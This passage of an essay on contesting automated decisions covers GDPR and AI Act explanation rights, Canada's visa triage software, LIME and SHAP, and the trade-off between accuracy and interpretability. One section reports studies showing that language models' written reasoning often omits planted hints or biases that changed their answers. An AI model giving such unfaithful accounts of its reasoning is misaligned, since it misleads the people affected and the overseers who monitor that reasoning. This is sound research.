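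These results are largely compatible with Huang and Grote's view that the right counterfactual can support a challenge, although they seem to contradict it. Evidence of an error nearby may justify a review even if it does not justify a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave discrimination aside and consider only whether a decision is accurate by the decision-maker's own standards. If April would have made the list had she been white, she doesn't have to prove that the system wrongly predicted how well she would do the job.

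Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is evidence that the data were wrong. If Marta proves that the deposit was not income, and the software approves her application once the figure is corrected, the office can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own software. To show this, she needs to see her data and test whether correcting them changes the result.

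A person may also need evidence that the system never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she might show the school her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional evidence does not, on average, lead to more wrong decisions, and may lead to fewer, if the decision-maker makes the best possible use of its information. But the school probably has no model that can use handwritten notes, so the student will have to persuade a person. An explanation of the software's output would help her only by showing what she has to rebut.

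The most contentious kind is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Suppose a bank trained 100 equally good models that differed only in those numbers, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of getting her case wrong.

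Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as grounds for contesting the decision, and recommend telling people about it. It is a good reason to have a person review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the refusal, because the 30 per cent measures how unreliable the procedure is for this applicant, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If the bank had approved her loan, the same figures would have given equal reason to doubt the approval.

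A person can use all this evidence to hold decision-makers to their own rules. Marta could show that the office had applied its income limit to the wrong figure, but not that the limit was too low or that income should not count. Those objections concern the reasons for the rule, which she would have to look for in legislation and policy documents, because analysing the software cannot reveal them.

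### Do opaque decisions lack legitimacy?

Some philosophers argue that public bodies owe Marta those reasons whether or not she would win an appeal. Their argument relies on public reason, an idea associated with the political philosopher John Rawls. Roughly, those who exercise political power should justify it by principles that citizens can share even though they disagree about religion and morality. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the argument and attributes its fullest version to the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. It runs roughly as follows:

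1. Anyone who exercises public power over people's vital interests must justify their decisions to the people affected.
2. To justify a decision, they must give reasons that those people can examine and could reasonably accept.
3. When an opaque system makes the decision, nobody can give such reasons for it.
4. So decisions of this kind are illegitimate, and the law should require organisations to be able to explain them.

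Human decisions are opaque too. A judge may not know what moved her, and her written reasons may be incomplete. Maclure answers this objection by arguing that institutions make up for the weaknesses of individuals. Courts and review bodies make officials state their reasons in public and let other people test them, and nothing similar exists for a network of learned weights.

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) supports this reply with an account of what giving reasons does in law. People who have to defend a decision tend to make it more carefully, because they care how others will judge them. Software does not care how it is judged, so adding an explanation tool will not make it more careful. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explainable AI does little for the people affected but is very good at making them trust the system. That should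 worry supporters of the legitimacy argument, because a public body could meet a legal duty to explain by issuing plausible explanations that people accept, without giving anyone a real chance to object.

Da Silva's own objection is that public reason requires less than the argument assumes. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing exactly how it works, and nobody thinks this is illegitimate. Institutional checks justify its use. Researchers run trials, regulators review safety and effectiveness, health services decide what to fund, and professional bodies issue guidelines on when to prescribe it. If an opaque diagnostic tool passes similar checks, and the authorities give good reasons for allowing it, they have justified its use to the public without explaining how it reaches each result. Da Silva defends this mainly for lower-risk tools, and wants to strengthen the existing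 checks.

This is a strong reply for medicine, because the patient and the doctor want the same thing, the patient can usually refuse the treatment, and researchers can find out whether patients get better. Marta, by contrast, cannot take her claim to another benefits office, and no later event will show whether she was entitled to the money. Approval of the system as a whole does not answer her complaint either, because even if it decides 95 per cent of cases correctly, hers may be one it gets wrong.

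Da Silva's standard allows for this complaint. He measures medical rationing against a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which requires public decisions, relevant reasons and a chance for review and appeal. He thinks opaque AI can meet all of these requirements. It can, but only if the appeal is more than a second run of the same software. Marta must be able to learn which rule and facts counted against her, and the person who hears her appeal must have the power to decide differently.

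None of this requires the software to be explainable. An official could set its output aside, apply the published rules to Marta's file and tell her the reasons for the new decision. These would be the real reasons, because the official would have based the decision on them. The third premise is therefore too strong: an institution can give reasons even when its software cannot supply them. But the official would have to reconsider the case, because looking for a respectable reason to support the software's answer would repeat the mistake of the employer who discovers April's forged diploma after rejecting her. The legitimacy argument thus supports a right to a reasoned decision, and explainable AI is only one way to respect that right.

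### What European law requires

European law gives people some of what they need to contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where such decisions are allowed, the person affected can generally obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

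The leading judgment on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

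The judgment also suggests that it may be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the weaknesses already described. The GDPR's right of access thus requires the company to explain the procedure it applied to the person, but not to show that the procedure was good or that the result was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more generously. They argue that the right to express a point of view should include submitting new evidence, and this fits the wording of Article 22 well. They also argue that the right to an explanation could cover testing alternative inputs and learning how far equally good models disagree. Telling people about that disagreement would go considerably further than anything the court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

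Companies may also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company cannot settle this for itself and must inform an authority or a court, which then balances the interests involved. One reason for this caution, given in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), is that decision-makers who warn about trade secrets, or about applicants who might cheat the system, may really be protecting themselves from scrutiny. Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with error rates, which an organisation can publish without much risk of revealing secrets or helping applicants cheat. Under their proposal, the law would presume that the organisation has to disclose more if its system makes many more mistakes about one group than another,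 or errs mostly in one direction. This would help people like Marta, who cannot discover such a pattern from a single refusal.

The GDPR's right to contest does not normally cover cases like April's, in which a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring, public benefits and visas. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

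The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which this right would apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. An organisation could still dispute this, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part.

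Article 86 comes somewhat closer than the GDPR to what April wants. Explaining the system's role again describes only procedure, but the "main elements of the decision" could include the considerations Herbert relied on. If he can say only that he followed the recommendation, the company will find it hard to give her a meaningful explanation, so he also needs the system's reasons himself. The article does not require his considerations to be good ones. It entitles April to an explanation that may help her argue that the decision was unjustified, but other law, such as discrimination law, determines whether she wins.

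### Canada's visa system

An interpretable model may do little to help the people it affects, as a Canadian case shows. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications from abroad for temporary visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's official assessment of this system, and an expert review of it, with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

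The system does well by the usual standards. The expert reviewers praised its decision tree for being transparent, and when they suggested trying more complex models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The software sorts applications by complexity and can find that an applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but only an officer can refuse an application. The officer does not see the software's rules or its analysis of the case.

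Applicants had great difficulty understanding their refusals. One man applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and reported that he had 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada, citing insufficient assets for the purpose of his trip. A friend asked on Reddit, "Is this not enough?" and explained that the man had more money for the whole journey but had thought the form asked only about the layover.

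Marta learned how much she had missed the limit by, but not whether the limit was right. This man received a reason but did not learn how much money would have been enough, or whether the officer thought 1,500 dollars was all he had. If the officer did think so, the man could have contested the refusal by correcting the facts. Other applicants compared their cases to guess the criteria, and advised one another to prove that they owned property or to submit letters from their employers.

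The applicant needed the officer's reasons for refusing him, in more detail than a standard phrase. Publishing the decision tree would not have provided them, because the tree did not make the refusal. It did affect him, since it might have found him eligible but instead left the decision to an officer. The official assessment gives little detail about which features of an application lead to this. The department could explain its model to auditors, but that explanation was of no use to applicants.

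European law might not have helped him either. He probably could not have relied on the GDPR's right to contest, because an officer made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers visa systems, but only where the decision is based on the system's output, and the officer never saw the analysis. Keeping the analysis from the officer protects the officer's independence but also makes it harder for an applicant to establish what part the software played.

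Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, but only about 5 per cent belonged to the groups of posts on temporary visas that they analysed. People frustrated by a refusal are probably more likely to post than people whose visas arrived on time, so the study cannot show how common such experiences are. It does show what some applicants lacked, and that the government's documents were not written to provide it. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk in the official assessment asked for a longer written answer.

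The posts also describe harm from delay, which better explanations would not remove. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate, a level meant for effects that can be reversed. But applicants described waiting for months while weddings, jobs and family visits depended on the answer. After an earlier refusal, one pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her for the birth in November was unsure whether to apply again or wait until the following year. A successful challenge would have been of little use to her if it had taken until December.

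## Whether current explanations state a system's reasons

If Herbert's company bought an explanation tool, he would probably get a list of inputs with a number beside each, such as "postcode: −0.2". That looks like a reason against April, with its weight, but he would need to know where the number came from to tell whether it is one.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. But the usual tools for explaining complex models are now post-hoc, so whatever explains April's ranking took no part in producing it. The best-known are LIME and SHAP.

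### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one output at a time, and for April it would work roughly like this:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of her application, for instance with another postcode or two years less experience.
2. It runs every copy through the hiring model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her real application.
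4. It looks for a simple formula, such as *score = b + w₁ × experience + w₂ × postcode*, that comes close to the recorded scores, above all for the copies with large weights.
5. It reports the numbers *w₁* and *w₂* as the explanation.

Let *f(z)* be the hiring model's score for a copy *z*, *g(z)* the formula's score and *π(z)* the copy's weight. LIME chooses the formula that minimises the sum of *π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]²* over all the copies, plus a penalty for using many inputs.

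LIME's formula approximates the model only for cases close to April's. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare it to a straight line that touches a curve, staying close to it around that point and departing from it elsewhere. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, the numbers LIME gives him will differ from those it would give Stacey, although the same model assessed both.

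SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and his co-authors illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice has the better passenger rating. If she orders the taxi, the fare is 10 dollars and rises by 10 when Bob joins. If Bob orders it, the fare is 15 dollars and rises by 5 when Alice joins. Alice adds 10 dollars when she is first and 5 when she is second, so her share is the average, 7.50 dollars. Bob adds 15 and 10, so his share is 12.50.

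SHAP treats the inputs as the passengers and the model's output as the fare. Suppose that the hiring model uses only postcode and experience, that the average score is 0.60, and that April scores 0.50. If SHAP adds her postcode first, the expected score falls to 0.45, and adding her experience then raises it to 0.50. If it adds her experience first, the expected score rises to 0.75, and adding her postcode then lowers it to 0.50. Her postcode lowers the score by 0.15 in one order and 0.25 in the other, so SHAP gives it the average, −0.20. Her experience raises the score by 0.05 or 0.15, so its contribution is +0.10. The two contributions add up to −0.10, the difference between her score and the average.

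With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so SHAP usually estimates the averages. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from other applicants, and its results depend on who those applicants are. April's experience may count in her favour when she is compared with everyone who applied, but against her when she is compared with the people on the shortlist.

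### What "postcode: −0.2" leaves out

The number shows whether April's postcode counted for or against her and by how much, which is more detail than many managers would give her. But a postcode is not in itself a reason for or against hiring someone. A two-hour commute might be a weak reason against hiring April, while the fact that most of her neighbours are Black is no reason at all. Her postcode is associated with both facts, and the model may have no internal way to distinguish them.

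The number also doesn't show how the postcode affected the score. In the example, April's experience adds 0.15 to the score before SHAP takes her postcode into account, but only 0.05 afterwards. The postcode counts against her and also makes her experience count for less, so it is partly what Baum and colleagues call an attenuator. SHAP divides this joint effect equally between the two inputs, and Herbert cannot recover it from the result. He might accept that a long commute counts a little against an applicant but find it absurd that it makes her years of management count for less.

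The number also does not show what the postcode was supposed to be a reason for. A model trained to predict who will stay in the job and a model trained to predict who will do it well could produce the same number. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a similar criticism of systems that learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The only justification such a system has for a decision is that "it maximized the reward", which does not explain why the decision was good.

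Baum and colleagues think LIME's output is a good starting point from which someone could build a reason explanation, though it is not one itself. If LIME highlights the long neck in a photograph that a model has labelled "giraffe", one can say that the model's reason was the animal's long neck. If it highlights the snow in a photograph labelled "wolf", one can say that the reason was the snow and that the model is faulty. This relies on their functional sense of a motivating reason, which requires no awareness. They are willing to say that a system reasons, in an undemanding sense, if it reliably gives certain recommendations when it has certain information.

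The proposal is undemanding, since a smoke alarm also responds reliably to information. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it fails on either of the two main philosophical views of reason explanations. On one view, a reason explanation identifies the mental causes or dispositions behind an action. Someone who acts for a reason takes it to count in favour of the action, and it is unclear how a black box's internal states could amount to this. On the other view, a reason explanation presents the decision as good from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives one should be able to answer further questions about why the decision seemed good, which presupposes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff thinks that black-box models and the tools for explaining them do not meet these conditions. He recommends calling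 the explanations causal, because talk of reasons may lead people to rely on them too much.

*The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later defence by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, starts from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. The earlier paper suggests why this might matter. A system that gives good recommendations across a wide range of cases is probably responding to the facts that make them good rather than getting lucky. But a system can also do well by responding to something that merely accompanies those facts. For example, a model that detects snow will identify wolves correctly as long as the photographs of wolves have snow in them.

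Marchettoni (2025) argues instead, in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, that what matters is whether a system can take part in giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network is. A hiring model that outputs only a score cannot do this, but a language model at least appears to. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that describing a system as choosing between alternatives helps explain why it did one thing rather than another, which is the kind of explanation people want. Such descriptions could be useful in this way even if they were false.

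Herbert doesn't need to settle much of this. If he wants to know whether April's postcode affected the recommendation, the functional sense is enough, and he could just as well call the postcode a cause. Graff's objection matters once Herbert asks why the postcode should count against her. A colleague could answer that question and then defend or withdraw the answer, but the tool can only repeat the number.

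### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Even the functional sense requires the explanation to be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. The paper divides this into four conditions. Every stated step must matter to the result, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps and not on something else. The account must not omit a critical factor. The reasoning should also be sound by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

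They partly acknowledge that the last condition is hard to reconcile with the others. A faithful explanation of a biased recommendation would have to report the bias, and therefore unsound reasoning. The first three conditions are the important ones for April's purposes.

An explanation can pass a test of how well it predicts a system's outputs and still be false. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a black box that predicts which offenders will commit further crimes. Age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated in the records it learned from. The system relies on ethnicity, but the explanation tool reports that it relies on age. Because of the correlation, the explanation will still predict many of the outputs correctly. Finding the error requires varying the factors separately. If changing only an offender's age in the data leaves the prediction the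 same, and changing only the ethnicity alters it, the explanation was wrong.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, thinks post-hoc explanations face a more basic problem, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the original model, and then nobody would need the original. This is true of an explanation that reproduces every output, but the definition given by Barez and colleagues requires only the important factors, which an explanation can give without repeating the whole computation. In practice, someone has to check that it identifies the right factors, and neither April nor Herbert can do that by reading it.

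### The written reasoning of language models

Language models seem to avoid the problems of LIME and SHAP because they can write out their reasons in sentences. A company could give a language model April's application and ask it to reason step by step before making a recommendation. The resulting text might weigh her commute against her experience and draw a conclusion, and so look just like a reason explanation.

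Researchers usually test this kind of reasoning by planting a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small language models multiple-choice questions, then asked each question again with a hint that pointed to a different option, chosen at random. The hint was either a statement that a Stanford professor thought this option was correct, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the option. If a model switched to the suggested option, the hint had very probably changed its answer, and a second model checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning omitted it in at least 80 per cent of the switches, and almost always when the hint was in the metadata or marked by black squares.

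Larger models that companies had trained to reason at length did better, but they still usually did not acknowledge the hint. In a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. These models are now old. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested several families of reasoning models, found much higher rates, but they varied with the automatic judge used. One judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7 per cent and another at 82.6 per cent. On hints that tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, their results differed by 43 percentage points. Herbert therefore cannot rely on any single figure to decide how far to trust what a model writes.

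*Lie to Me* also found that models' preliminary reasoning showed awareness of hints that their final answers left out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight models. This gap matters to April because a company would be more likely to send her the final answer than the pages of reasoning before it.

A hint about a quiz answer is an artificial influence, but other research has looked for hidden influences in decisions like Herbert's. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models that decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. It looked for factors that significantly changed the decisions but largely went unmentioned in the written reasoning, and found some in the hiring task.

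Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning does not by itself explain a model's output. One reason they give is that a language model processes information along many routes at once, while a text can follow only one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, researchers who traced its internal activity found that it combined a calculation with something like a remembered table of approximate sums. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Because several routes can lead to the same answer, a written step may also have no effect on the answer. In another experiment, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

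Training does little to correct this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes that developers accepted written reasoning because models that wrote it out got more answers right. Better answers are evidence that the text helps, but not that it accurately reports the model's reasoning. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that written steps can reveal a system's reasoning only if the system reasons by means of them. If a conventional scoring model rejected April and a language model then wrote an explanation, that explanation would have played no part in the rejection.

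Many researchers nevertheless treat such text as an explanation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. About 22 per cent, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the text as a true account of the model's computation.

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short explanation has to leave things out, but what it does mention may still have affected the answer. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of these cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one setting, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers. They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least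 once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts hardly raised this chance with the metadata and the black squares.

This fairly corrects the claim that written reasoning is mere decoration. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they still recommend reading the reasoning to monitor models. But if the model's text mentions April's commute, which counted a little, and omits her race, which decided the matter, everything it says may be true and it is still useless to her. If only one of 16 attempts mentions her race, that would help only if somebody made all 16 and knew which one to believe.

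### The double-standard argument

People are not especially good at stating their own reasons either. Psychologists led by Petter Johansson showed participants two photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The psychologists then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

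Some philosophers argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. People often do not know what caused their decisions, and the reasons they give are simplifications or inventions. Since we generally accept those reasons as good enough, these philosophers think it is unfair to demand a complete and accurate causal account from a machine. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli acknowledges that explanations of deep networks are often easy to interpret but not faithful to how the network computes. According to Peters, Zerilli asks only that these explanations predict the system's outputs at least as well as people's explanations predict people's decisions.

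People do apply a double standard to explanations from humans and machines. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that if someone serves a vegan lunch and says "I thought it was the right thing to do", people may readily accept this, but they would be less ready to take a machine's word for it. This leaves open whether people have good reason to treat the two differently.

Peters thinks it does. When people give a reason, they report on their own minds and also commit themselves to thinking and acting in line with that reason. They can expect criticism if they fail to. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires another with even less will have to explain herself. Giving reasons therefore tends to make them true, at least for the future. Peters calls this the regulative function of reasons and finds some support for it in later versions of the experiment with the photographs.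 When participants chose between the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had mistakenly defended. In a study of political opinions, participants received false feedback about which side of an issue they had supported. Many adopted the opinion attributed to them, and a week later the change had lasted best among those who had given reasons for it.

Current explanation tools do not bind a system to the reasons they report. LIME can report that a hiring model relies on experience, but the report has no effect on how the model treats the next applicant. If the report is wrong, it stays wrong until a programmer notices. Peters adds that explanations in the form of human reasons may mislead people here, because they are used to reasons that bind the person who gives them.

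### A manager who rationalises and a system that obeys

Suppose that Herbert, deciding without any software, rejects April out of prejudice and sincerely tells her it was because she lacks experience. If Peters is right, Herbert will now feel some pressure to take experience seriously, and next month he may turn down an inexperienced white man he would otherwise have hired. That is an improvement for later applicants, but his explanation to April is still false. Peters accepts that a commitment cannot change the cause of a past decision, but the past decision is the one that matters to someone contesting it.

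The pressure also depends on somebody noticing inconsistency. Peters argues that because complaints of inconsistency are fairly rare, people must mostly live up to their stated reasons. But in hiring, complaints may be rare because rejected applicants never see one another's files. A manager who fills two posts a year can give a different reason each time without anyone comparing them. Even a manager who holds himself to his stated reasons may adopt a bad rule. If he says he rejected April because she would not have fitted in, and then judges every applicant by that standard, he becomes more predictable but also more unfair.

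Peters's argument is therefore strongest where colleagues or courts regularly check decisions against the reasons given. He says it applies especially to fields like medicine and law. The argument doesn't show that the reasons people first give are usually faithful.

Suppose the company builds a system that must follow its own explanations. The system outputs a rule, such as requiring five years of management experience, and the software then applies only that rule. It will follow the rule more strictly than any manager, since a manager can be tempted to break it. Peters doubts that anyone would want such a system. Companies use black boxes because complexity makes them accurate, and if the rule alone determined the decisions, the black box would be redundant.

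Even when people have chosen the criteria for a decision, there is often something left for the machine to learn. Babic and colleagues give the example of a law school that admits students only on their college grades and entrance test scores. The school may still not know which combination of the two identifies the most talented applicants, and software can work that out from past results. The resulting formula would be an interpretable model, and its explanations would bind it because they would be the procedure itself. However, such a system cannot recognise that it has stated a bad rule and take it back.

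The rule also has to come before the cases. If a system could read April's file first and then state a rule that excluded her, it would follow the rule, but its choice of rule would remain unexplained. Managers can do the same by writing a job description around a favourite candidate. Regulation by stated reasons gives April some protection from people or machines only if someone fixed the reasons before the decision and applies them to everyone else.

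### Whether a justification is enough

If faithful explanations are so hard to get, it may be better to ask for justifications instead. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor notes that people's reasons for wanting explanations of automated decisions often seem to call for explanations that are difficult or impossible to obtain. Babic and colleagues think that tools like LIME are meant to supply motivating reasons and fail, and that people affected by a decision are owed normative reasons instead. They call a system justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for the way its use distributes benefits and harms. They think people can trust such a system without understanding it if it is also reliable.

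Their main example is a black-box system that has ranked 100 patients waiting for kidney transplants. The first 50 places all go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, who is Black, is in 57th place. To judge whether this is right, one would ask how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would bring, and one would insist that race play no part. One can do this without looking inside the software, and on these facts the ranking is very hard to justify. Conversely, a simple and fully transparent system that lowered a patient's chances for driving a red sports car should be rejected, even though everyone could understand it.

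Babic and colleagues leave open whether a justification should appeal to the outcome or to the procedure, and suspect that the answer varies. For example, drawing lots might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but not for kidneys in ordinary circumstances. They insist that people, not software, should provide the justification, because this takes moral reasoning. Peters (2024) is more hopeful about explainable AI, and argues in *Living with Uncertainty*, when discussing AI in science, that it can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. This is compatible with his earlier view, since a reason can support a conclusion without regulating the system that reached it.

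Babic and colleagues compare justifications to appeals in American federal courts to show that a justification need not identify the decision-maker's motives. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not speculate about her actual motives. But the comparison supports their argument less than it seems to. The trial judge wrote an opinion and has to stand by it, whereas a black box's output comes with no reasons, so somebody else has to think of them afterwards. Babic and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect in roughly this way. They also make an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe. This exception is more important than they suggest, because it means that what a decision was based on can make it wrong, even if the opinion is excellent.

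Discrimination raises the same problem as the bribe. The company could probably justify preferring another candidate to April, since several people could have done the job well. But if the system rejected her because of her race, she has been wronged, and that justification does not answer her complaint. At worst, a duty to justify would encourage the company to look for respectable reasons that had no influence on the decision, as with the forged diploma.

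April may not need a faithful explanation, though. She needs evidence about whether her race made a difference, and auditors can get some by submitting pairs of test applications that differ in the applicant's race, as long as they also vary details closely associated with race. If the system treats the pairs alike, its inner workings matter much less. Such an audit can rule out a particular bad reason. Together with a justification for the outcome, that might satisfy April that the company had treated her fairly, but she would still not know what had counted against her.

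A justification can achieve more on its own when the standard is more definite. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital has promised to treat the sickest patients first, judged by something like fever or lung capacity. A patient who has to wait can compare his readings with those of the patients ahead of him. He can also object that the measurements miss more illness in Black patients than in white ones, and the hospital would have to answer. If the order of treatment matches a fair measure of sickness, he has little reason to care how the software produced it. Herbert's company promised to hire the best candidate, but it has no similar way to measure who is best.

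## Accuracy against explainability in public decisions

An interpretable model avoids unfaithful explanations, because the rules people can read are the rules that produced the output. A benefits office could assess Marta's claim with a short points score and show her the score. The usual objection is that a points score makes more mistakes than a complex model, so some people would get a wrong decision for the sake of an explanation. A patient with a suspected stroke might well prefer the right diagnosis to an explanation.

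### Two claims about the trade-off

Many AI developers assume that the easier a model is to explain, the less accurate it is. A points score gives a fixed number of points for each fact, so it misses cases where one fact changes how much another matters. A random forest can learn such patterns by combining hundreds of decision trees, but nobody can follow them all at once.

Cynthia Rudin, the critic of post-hoc explanations, rejects this assumption. She argued in 2019 that organisations should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, because interpretable models usually do about as well. Her claim is most plausible for tabular data, which are arranged in rows and columns, and public policy relies heavily on such data. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least three quarters of some 80 projects listed by the organisation Data Science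 for Social Good used tabular data.

A little mathematics shows what the two sides disagree about. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, treats interpretability as a restriction on the models among which developers may choose. Let *H* be the set of all models they could train, *I* the interpretable ones among them, and *L(h)* the error of a model *h* on the available data. Since *I* is part of *H*, the restriction can never reduce the lowest possible error:

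lowest *L(h)* in *I* ≥ lowest *L(h)* in *H*

But the two sides of this inequality may be equal or nearly equal. Often many different models have almost the lowest possible error. If one of them is interpretable, choosing it sacrifices almost no accuracy, so there is a real trade-off only if none of them is. The inequality also holds only for the data on which developers measured the error. On new cases, a simple model can be more accurate than a complex one that has learned accidental patterns. To find out whether there is a trade-off, somebody has to train both kinds of model and compare them.

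### School grades and house prices

Bell and colleagues made this comparison for two decisions that a public body might face. In the first, models used data on 1,044 Portuguese school students to predict who would fail, so that the school could offer them extra tutoring. In the second, models used data on 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000 and so help tax assessors decide which to inspect. In both cases there were resources for only a quarter of the students or houses.

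There was hardly any trade-off in overall accuracy. In both cases the best black box was about 89 per cent accurate and the best interpretable model about 88 per cent. But overall accuracy means little here, because most students pass and most houses sell for less, so even a baseline dummy model reached 77 per cent for the students and 75 per cent for the houses. A school with few tutors needs to know how many of the students it selects are really at risk. Bell and colleagues therefore also measured how often the models were right about the quarter of cases with the highest scores. For the students, the best models of both kinds tied at 77 per cent. For the houses, the black box reached 85 per cent and the best interpretable model 78. If assessors inspected a quarter of all the houses, the black box would correctly identify about 380 more than the interpretable model.

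This exception matters because public services usually work under such limits. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, mention a mental health team that could reach only 200 people at a time and housing inspectors who could visit about 300 buildings a month. The tie for the students is also less reassuring because their records included absences and failures from the same year the models had to predict, which made the task easier. Bell and colleagues consider this harmless because it helped both kinds of model, but an easy task may leave a complex model little room to do better.

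Two surveys then tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. Each had 168 participants, one drawn from people working in education and the other from people working in property. Every participant saw one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations, and the interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. For each model, participants had to predict its output for a particular student or house and name the input that mattered most to the model overall.

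Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw the decision tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important, although the instructions indicated otherwise. Bell and colleagues suggest that too much information confuses people, and that users can know what a system does without knowing how it works, as most people do with a television.

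These results are good evidence that a simple model is not automatically easy to understand, but they do not show that a public body can use the most accurate model without losing any explainability. Participants saw a random forest, whereas the black box that did so well on the houses was an XGBoost model. On the same measure, the random forest did no better than the decision tree. Every participant also received information about the overall importance of the inputs, so even the black box without SHAP came with some explanation. Predicting an output also takes only a modest kind of understanding, since Herbert could do it without knowing why April's postcode counted against her.

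### Larger comparisons

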